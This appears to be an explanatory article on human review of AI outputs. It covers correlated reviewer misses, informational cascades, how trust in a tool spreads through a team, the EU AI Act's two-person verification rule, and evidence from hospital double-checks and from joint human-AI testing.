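The correlation coefficient, ρ, measures how far two reviewers' misses are from being independent. It is 0 when one reviewer's miss reveals nothing about the other's, and 1 when both always miss the same outputs. If each reviewer misses a share p, the share that both miss is

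p² + ρp(1 − p).

The p² term is the probability that two independent reviewers would both miss. The remaining term is the covariance of the two reviewers' results. If a miss counts as 1 and a catch as 0, each reviewer's result has variance p(1 − p), and the covariance is ρ times that variance.

| Who is checking | Each reviewer misses | ρ | Bad outputs that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 20% | – | 20% |
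| Two reviewers | 20% | 0 | 4% |
| Two reviewers | 20% | 0.4 | 10% |
| Two who slacken | 35% | 0 | 12% |
| Two who slacken | 35% | 0.4 | 21% |

In the last row, 0.35² + 0.4 × 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.21 of bad outputs get past both reviewers, so the pair does slightly worse than one careful person. With slackening alone or correlation alone, the pair would have done much better than that person. A planner who tests for only one of these problems could therefore wrongly conclude that a second reviewer is sure to help.

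If each reviewer has a miss rate of 35 percent, the pair loses its advantage over one reviewer once the correlation ρ is above about 0.34. With the slackening measured in Berlin, each reviewer's miss rate would rise from 20 to 40 percent, and the pair would lose its advantage at a correlation of 0.17. But the Berlin participants who expected individual feedback hardly slackened, and two reviewers who each still miss 20 percent do better than one at any correlation below 1.

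Two reviewers' misses can correlate because some errors are hard for everyone to see, or because both reviewers have looked at the same misleading AI output. A third person can also cause the correlation. Suppose two radiologists each miss 10 percent of errors normally and 40 percent when the head of department is waiting, and the head waits for both of them on the same third of scans. Even if they never speak to each other, they both miss ⅔ × 0.01 + ⅓ × 0.16 = 6 percent of errors. If their misses were independent, their average miss rate of 20 percent would make that figure 4 percent. The head's presence alone therefore produces a correlation of about 0.13.

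Correlation can also be negative. In the Berlin control-room experiment, both partners skipped the same diagnosis 13 percent of the time, slightly less than the 17 percent expected if they had skipped independently. Some participants may have checked more to make up for partners who checked little. These figures only measure whether anyone checked, though, and two people who both check can still miss the same mistake.

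Drug safety provides an example, though without an AI. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* describes 29 errors in ordering or preparing drugs that nurses could still have stopped at a double-check. All 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases, the nurses checked the step that contained the error but did not recognise it. If double-checks caught one such error in ten, they would miss all 29 only about 5 percent of the time. The catch rate could be higher if the researchers did not count errors that a check had corrected. Resuscitation is also rushed, and nurses on a quiet ward might catch more errors.

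### How rational reviewers can learn nothing from each other

Reviewers can all make the same mistake even when everyone works hard and reasons perfectly. In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) explain this through informational cascades, in which people who have seen what others did rationally copy them, whatever their own information suggests. A copied decision reveals nothing about the copier's own information, so the next person learns nothing new from it and copies too.

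Suppose an AI is right in 90 percent of cases. Reviewers then consider each case one after another, and each reviewer's own reading is right 70 percent of the time. They see the AI's answer and the earlier reviewers' decisions, but not one another's readings. Assume that their errors are independent and that wrongly accepting is as serious as wrongly rejecting.

The odds that the AI's answer is right start at 9 to 1. If the first reviewer's reading contradicts the answer, the odds fall by a factor of 7/3, to about 3.9 to 1. The AI is still 79 percent likely to be right, so the reviewer accepts. The second reviewer knows that the first would have accepted whatever their own reading showed, so the second learns nothing from the decision and also starts at 9 to 1. The same is true of every later reviewer, so a case file with a hundred approvals is exactly as likely to be wrong as one with none.

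If the reviewers share their private readings instead, doubts add up:

| Reviewers whose own reading contradicts the AI | Probability that the AI is right |
|---|---|
| None consulted | 90% |
| One | 79% |
| Two | 62% |
| Three | 41% |

Three dissenters outweigh the AI, provided nobody's reading supports it. Each supporting reading cancels one dissent.

However, sharing readings helps a small team only modestly. Three reviewers who pooled their readings would overrule the AI only when all of them disagreed with it, which would happen in about 34 of every 100 cases where it was wrong and 24 of every 900 where it was right. Over 1,000 cases, they would be right 910 times, compared with 900 for the AI alone. Seven reviewers who pooled their readings would be right about 939 times.

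The AI starts the cascade here because it is the most accurate source and goes first. In the model of Bikhchandani and colleagues, when the person with the most precise information decides first, everyone else follows. They suggest that it may be better for people to decide in order from least to best informed. For AI oversight, this would mean revealing the AI's answer after the reviewers have recorded theirs, and perhaps asking the trainee before the consultant.

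The seriousness of each mistake also matters. If accepting a wrong output is nine times as bad as rejecting a right one, the cost cancels the AI's 9-to-1 advantage, and the first reviewer should follow their own reading. The case then works like the basic example in the 1992 paper, where neither choice has an advantage at the start. A cascade begins once the first two decisions agree, which happens 79 percent of the time if reviewers toss a coin when the evidence is balanced. With r as each reviewer's accuracy, the chance that a long line of reviewers settles on the right decision is

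r(1 + r) / [2(1 − r + r²)].

For r = 0.7, this is about 75 percent, so dozens of reviewers who see only each other's decisions would be only slightly more accurate than one reviewer working alone.

*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) reviews evidence that people learn from others' choices in this way. Patients have refused good donor kidneys because earlier patients in the queue had refused them. In experiments, professionals from the Chicago Board of Trade followed other people's incorrect choices instead of their own information.

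Real reviewers may be less willing to follow an AI than the calculation assumes. The Swedish breast-screening panels dismissed 95 percent of the cases that only the AI had flagged. The 70 percent accuracy is also an average over easy and hard cases. On a clear scan, a radiologist's reading might be 95 percent reliable (odds of 19 to 1), which alone is enough to overrule the AI. Cascades are therefore most likely on ambiguous cases, where a hospital would most want a second opinion.

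### How trust in a tool spreads through a team

Colleagues also pass on general opinions of a tool. In *TIP* (trust inference and propagation), Guo, Yang and Shi (2023) model mathematically how these opinions spread. Their model builds on an approach that *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020) tested on data from 39 people, each judging drones for themselves.

In TIP, a person's trust in a machine runs from 0 to 1, and its expected value is α / (α + β). Good experiences add to α and bad ones to β. When the person uses the machine, its successes and failures provide the experiences. When a teammate reports trusting the machine more than the person does, α also rises, by

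ŝ × (trust in the teammate) × (teammate's trust in the machine − own trust in the machine).

The coefficient ŝ measures how strongly the person responds to good reports. If the teammate trusts the machine less, β rises by a similar amount, which has its own coefficient.

Suppose a radiologist has an α of 6 and a β of 4, so their trust in the bleeding tool is 0.6. A colleague whom they trust at 0.8 reports trusting the tool at 0.9. If ŝ is 5, α rises by 5 × 0.8 × (0.9 − 0.6) = 1.2, and the radiologist's trust in the tool becomes 7.2 / 11.2, or about 0.64. If the colleague repeats the same opinion the next day, that trust rises again to about 0.67, although neither of them has learned anything new about the tool. People may well behave like this, in which case repetition alone can make a team more confident.

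The researchers fitted the model to trust ratings from 15 pairs of people, who looked for threats in simulated scenes with two drones. One drone was right 90 percent of the time and the other 60 percent. In each of 15 sessions, each person worked with one drone, told their partner how much they trusted it, and then updated their trust in the drone their partner had used. The model's typical error was 0.057 for the better drone and 0.082 for the worse one, compared with 0.085 and 0.107 for a version that ignored the partner's reports.

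Some of this improvement was inevitable. TIP has two more adjustable numbers than the simpler version for each person and drone, and the researchers measured its errors on the same ratings they had used to fit it. The simpler version also could not update its estimate of someone's trust in a drone during any session in which the partner was using it, so it was bound to do badly if people responded to their partners at all. The experiment shows that people did respond to their partners, but not that TIP would predict how a new team behaves.

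The data also consist of trust ratings, not decisions to follow or reject a drone's advice. The experiment required partners to exchange ratings, and TIP assumes the ratings were honest. A radiologist who worries about seeming resistant to technology might praise a tool they privately distrust.

*Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) describes TIP as the first mathematical framework for teams of several people and several robots. It also points out a weakness in simulations of many interacting agents: modellers usually choose parameters that seem plausible instead of calibrating them to experiments. A single-reviewer model with one measured rate could easily predict better than a detailed team model with many guessed parameters.

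### The two-person rule in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act already requires a second reviewer for certain biometric identifications. Under Article 14(5), organisations may not act on them unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" them (European Commission, *Article 14*, text as of 27 July 2026).

The rule covers remote biometric identification, in which a system identifies people without their active involvement by comparing a face, voice or other characteristic with a database. The European Commission's *Biometrics* gives the example of searching a stadium's camera footage for offenders after an incident. The rule does not cover phone unlocking or stadium gates where visitors step in front of a camera. EU or national lawmakers can also exempt systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum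 if they consider the requirement disproportionate.

The requirement is not yet in force. It and the other rules for this category of high-risk systems begin to apply on 2 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) shows that the original date was 2 August 2026.

The rest of Article 14 mostly concerns the relationship between a person and a machine. It says overseers should be able to understand the system, override or stop it, and remain aware of automation bias. It does not mention pressure from colleagues or superiors.

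Because both people must confirm a match, the rule prevents some wrongful identifications but also some correct ones. Suppose each verifier wrongly confirms 20 percent of false matches and wrongly rejects 10 percent of true ones. If they judge independently, the pair confirms 4 percent of false matches (0.2²) and rejects 19 percent of true ones (1 − 0.9²). The Act's Recital 73 gives the serious consequences of an incorrect match as the reason for the rule.

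### What "separately" has to mean

Article 14 does not specify how separate the two verifications must be. *Recital 73*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, allows both people to belong to the same organisation and one of them to be the person operating the system. It adds that automatically recording both verifications in the system's logs could be sufficient. But a log with two confirmations would look the same whether the second person had examined the images or merely agreed with the first.

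Hospitals have long seen what can happen to such a rule. *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020) reports observations of 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses of medicine at a children's hospital, where policy required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses.

| What the second nurse did | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Checked independently | 36 | 1.0% |
| Checked after the first nurse had shared information that could influence the result | 3,296 | 92.5% |
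| Checked incompletely or not at all | 231 | 6.5% |

Nearly every dose was therefore checked by a second person, but that check was hardly ever independent. The required double-checks were not significantly associated with fewer errors. The estimated odds of an error were 11 percent lower with a double-check, but the data were compatible with anything from 35 percent lower to 21 percent higher. Each check took an average of 6.4 minutes, or about 107 hours of work per thousand doses.

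There were only 36 independent checks, too few to show that such checks fail. When nurses double-checked a dose without being required to, the odds of an error were 29 percent lower. They may have paid more attention to a check they considered worthwhile, but nurses who volunteer for extra checks may also be more careful in other ways.

*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study of children's wards, helps explain why nurses rarely checked independently. Two nurses had to sign for each medicine, but they were short of time and often already knew the patient and the dose. One nurse saw no need to repeat the whole process for an unchanged dose: "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". The researchers considered the second check "performative at best". People verifying matches from a face recognition system that is usually right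 could easily come to feel, like this nurse, that a full check is unnecessary.

If "separately" means only that two people must each press a button, the second can copy the first. If the second does, their misses have a correlation of 1, and the pair stops no more false matches than the first person would alone. A stronger reading would follow *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, which advises the second nurse to compare the prepared dose directly with the original order and not to look at the first nurse's verification until finished. For biometric identification, each verifier would compare the images and record an answer before seeing the other's, which would prevent a cascade between them.

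It would not make both of them independent of the AI. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends that reviewers record a judgement before they see the machine's recommendation. That is difficult when the task is to verify a match, because the verifier already knows that the system has proposed one. Software could instead hide the system's similarity score and show its candidate among several similar faces, so that the verifier would have to pick out the right person or decide that none of them matched.

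Even verifiers who cannot influence each other may make the same mistakes. A face recognition system that searches a large database will tend to produce false matches between people who look alike, and those are the matches most likely to fool both verifiers. Knowing that someone else will check may also make both less careful, even if they work separately, as the Berlin partners did. An organisation could plant known false matches and show each verifier how many they had confirmed, which would give them the kind of individual feedback that prevented this in Berlin.

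Separate screens also do not remove the influence of rank. If both verifiers report to a manager who is eager to name a suspect, both have the same reason to confirm the AI's match. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* says that a reviewer should be independent of the team that builds or operates the AI. Recital 73 is less strict because it lets the operator be one of the two verifiers.

### Testing reviewers together

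Morey, Rayo and Woods argue that organisations should test people and AI together before using AI where mistakes are dangerous. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes their experiment with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant rated how concerned they were about the patient in each of ten cases. They had no AI help for some cases, and for others they saw the AI's prediction that the patient would need emergency care, its notes on relevant data, or both.

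*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the researchers' own account, reports that participants did 53 to 67 percent better with the AI's most accurate predictions than without its help, and 96 to 120 percent worse with its most misleading ones. Performance meant how well participants' concern distinguished emergencies from other cases, so a drop of 100 percent means they were equally concerned about both, and a larger drop means they were more concerned about the patients who were not in danger. Adding the AI's notes to its predictions made no significant difference.

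The algorithm's misleading predictions led participants to misjudge patients they would otherwise have assessed correctly. Testing the algorithm and the participants separately would have been much more reassuring. The algorithm performed poorly on some cases that unaided participants found easy, so a planner might have expected participants to catch its mistakes there. Participants' miss rate without the AI was of little use for predicting their miss rate with it.

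The participants judged the cases individually, so the experiment gives no direct evidence about colleagues. But the problem is similar, because testing a reviewer alone leaves out colleagues who may change the reviewer's behaviour. In other experiments, results from people working alone have been a poor guide to teams, sometimes overestimating their performance and sometimes underestimating it. Pairs in the Berlin control room covered less than the lone participants' rate of checking implied, while students solving logic puzzles with a chatbot did better in teams than alone. In the intensive-care simulation, however, a test without the nurse's arguments would have given nearly the same result.

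According to Ohio State University's *Data Science Spotlight* (2025), the researchers propose that organisations should, at a minimum, evaluate people and AI together and include both cases where the AI performs well and cases where it performs badly. A hospital where several people share the oversight could also compare lone reviewers with the real team, including whoever normally waits for the result.

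Such a test should record each person's private judgement as well as the team's decision. Suppose two radiologists see the same 100 planted errors, each misses 35, and both miss the same 21. Then ρ is (0.21 − 0.35²) / (0.35 × 0.65), or about 0.38. The private judgements would also show how often someone noticed an error that the team accepted.

The number of planted errors a hospital needs depends on how much a second reviewer is likely to help. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the miss rate from 20 to 4 percent, at the usual 5 percent significance level, it would need about 65 planted errors for the lone reviewers and another 65 for the pairs. Detecting a fall from 20 to 12 percent, the benefit left after both reviewers become less careful, would take about 330 for each group. A department that planted two errors a day would need about eleven months to plant all 660.
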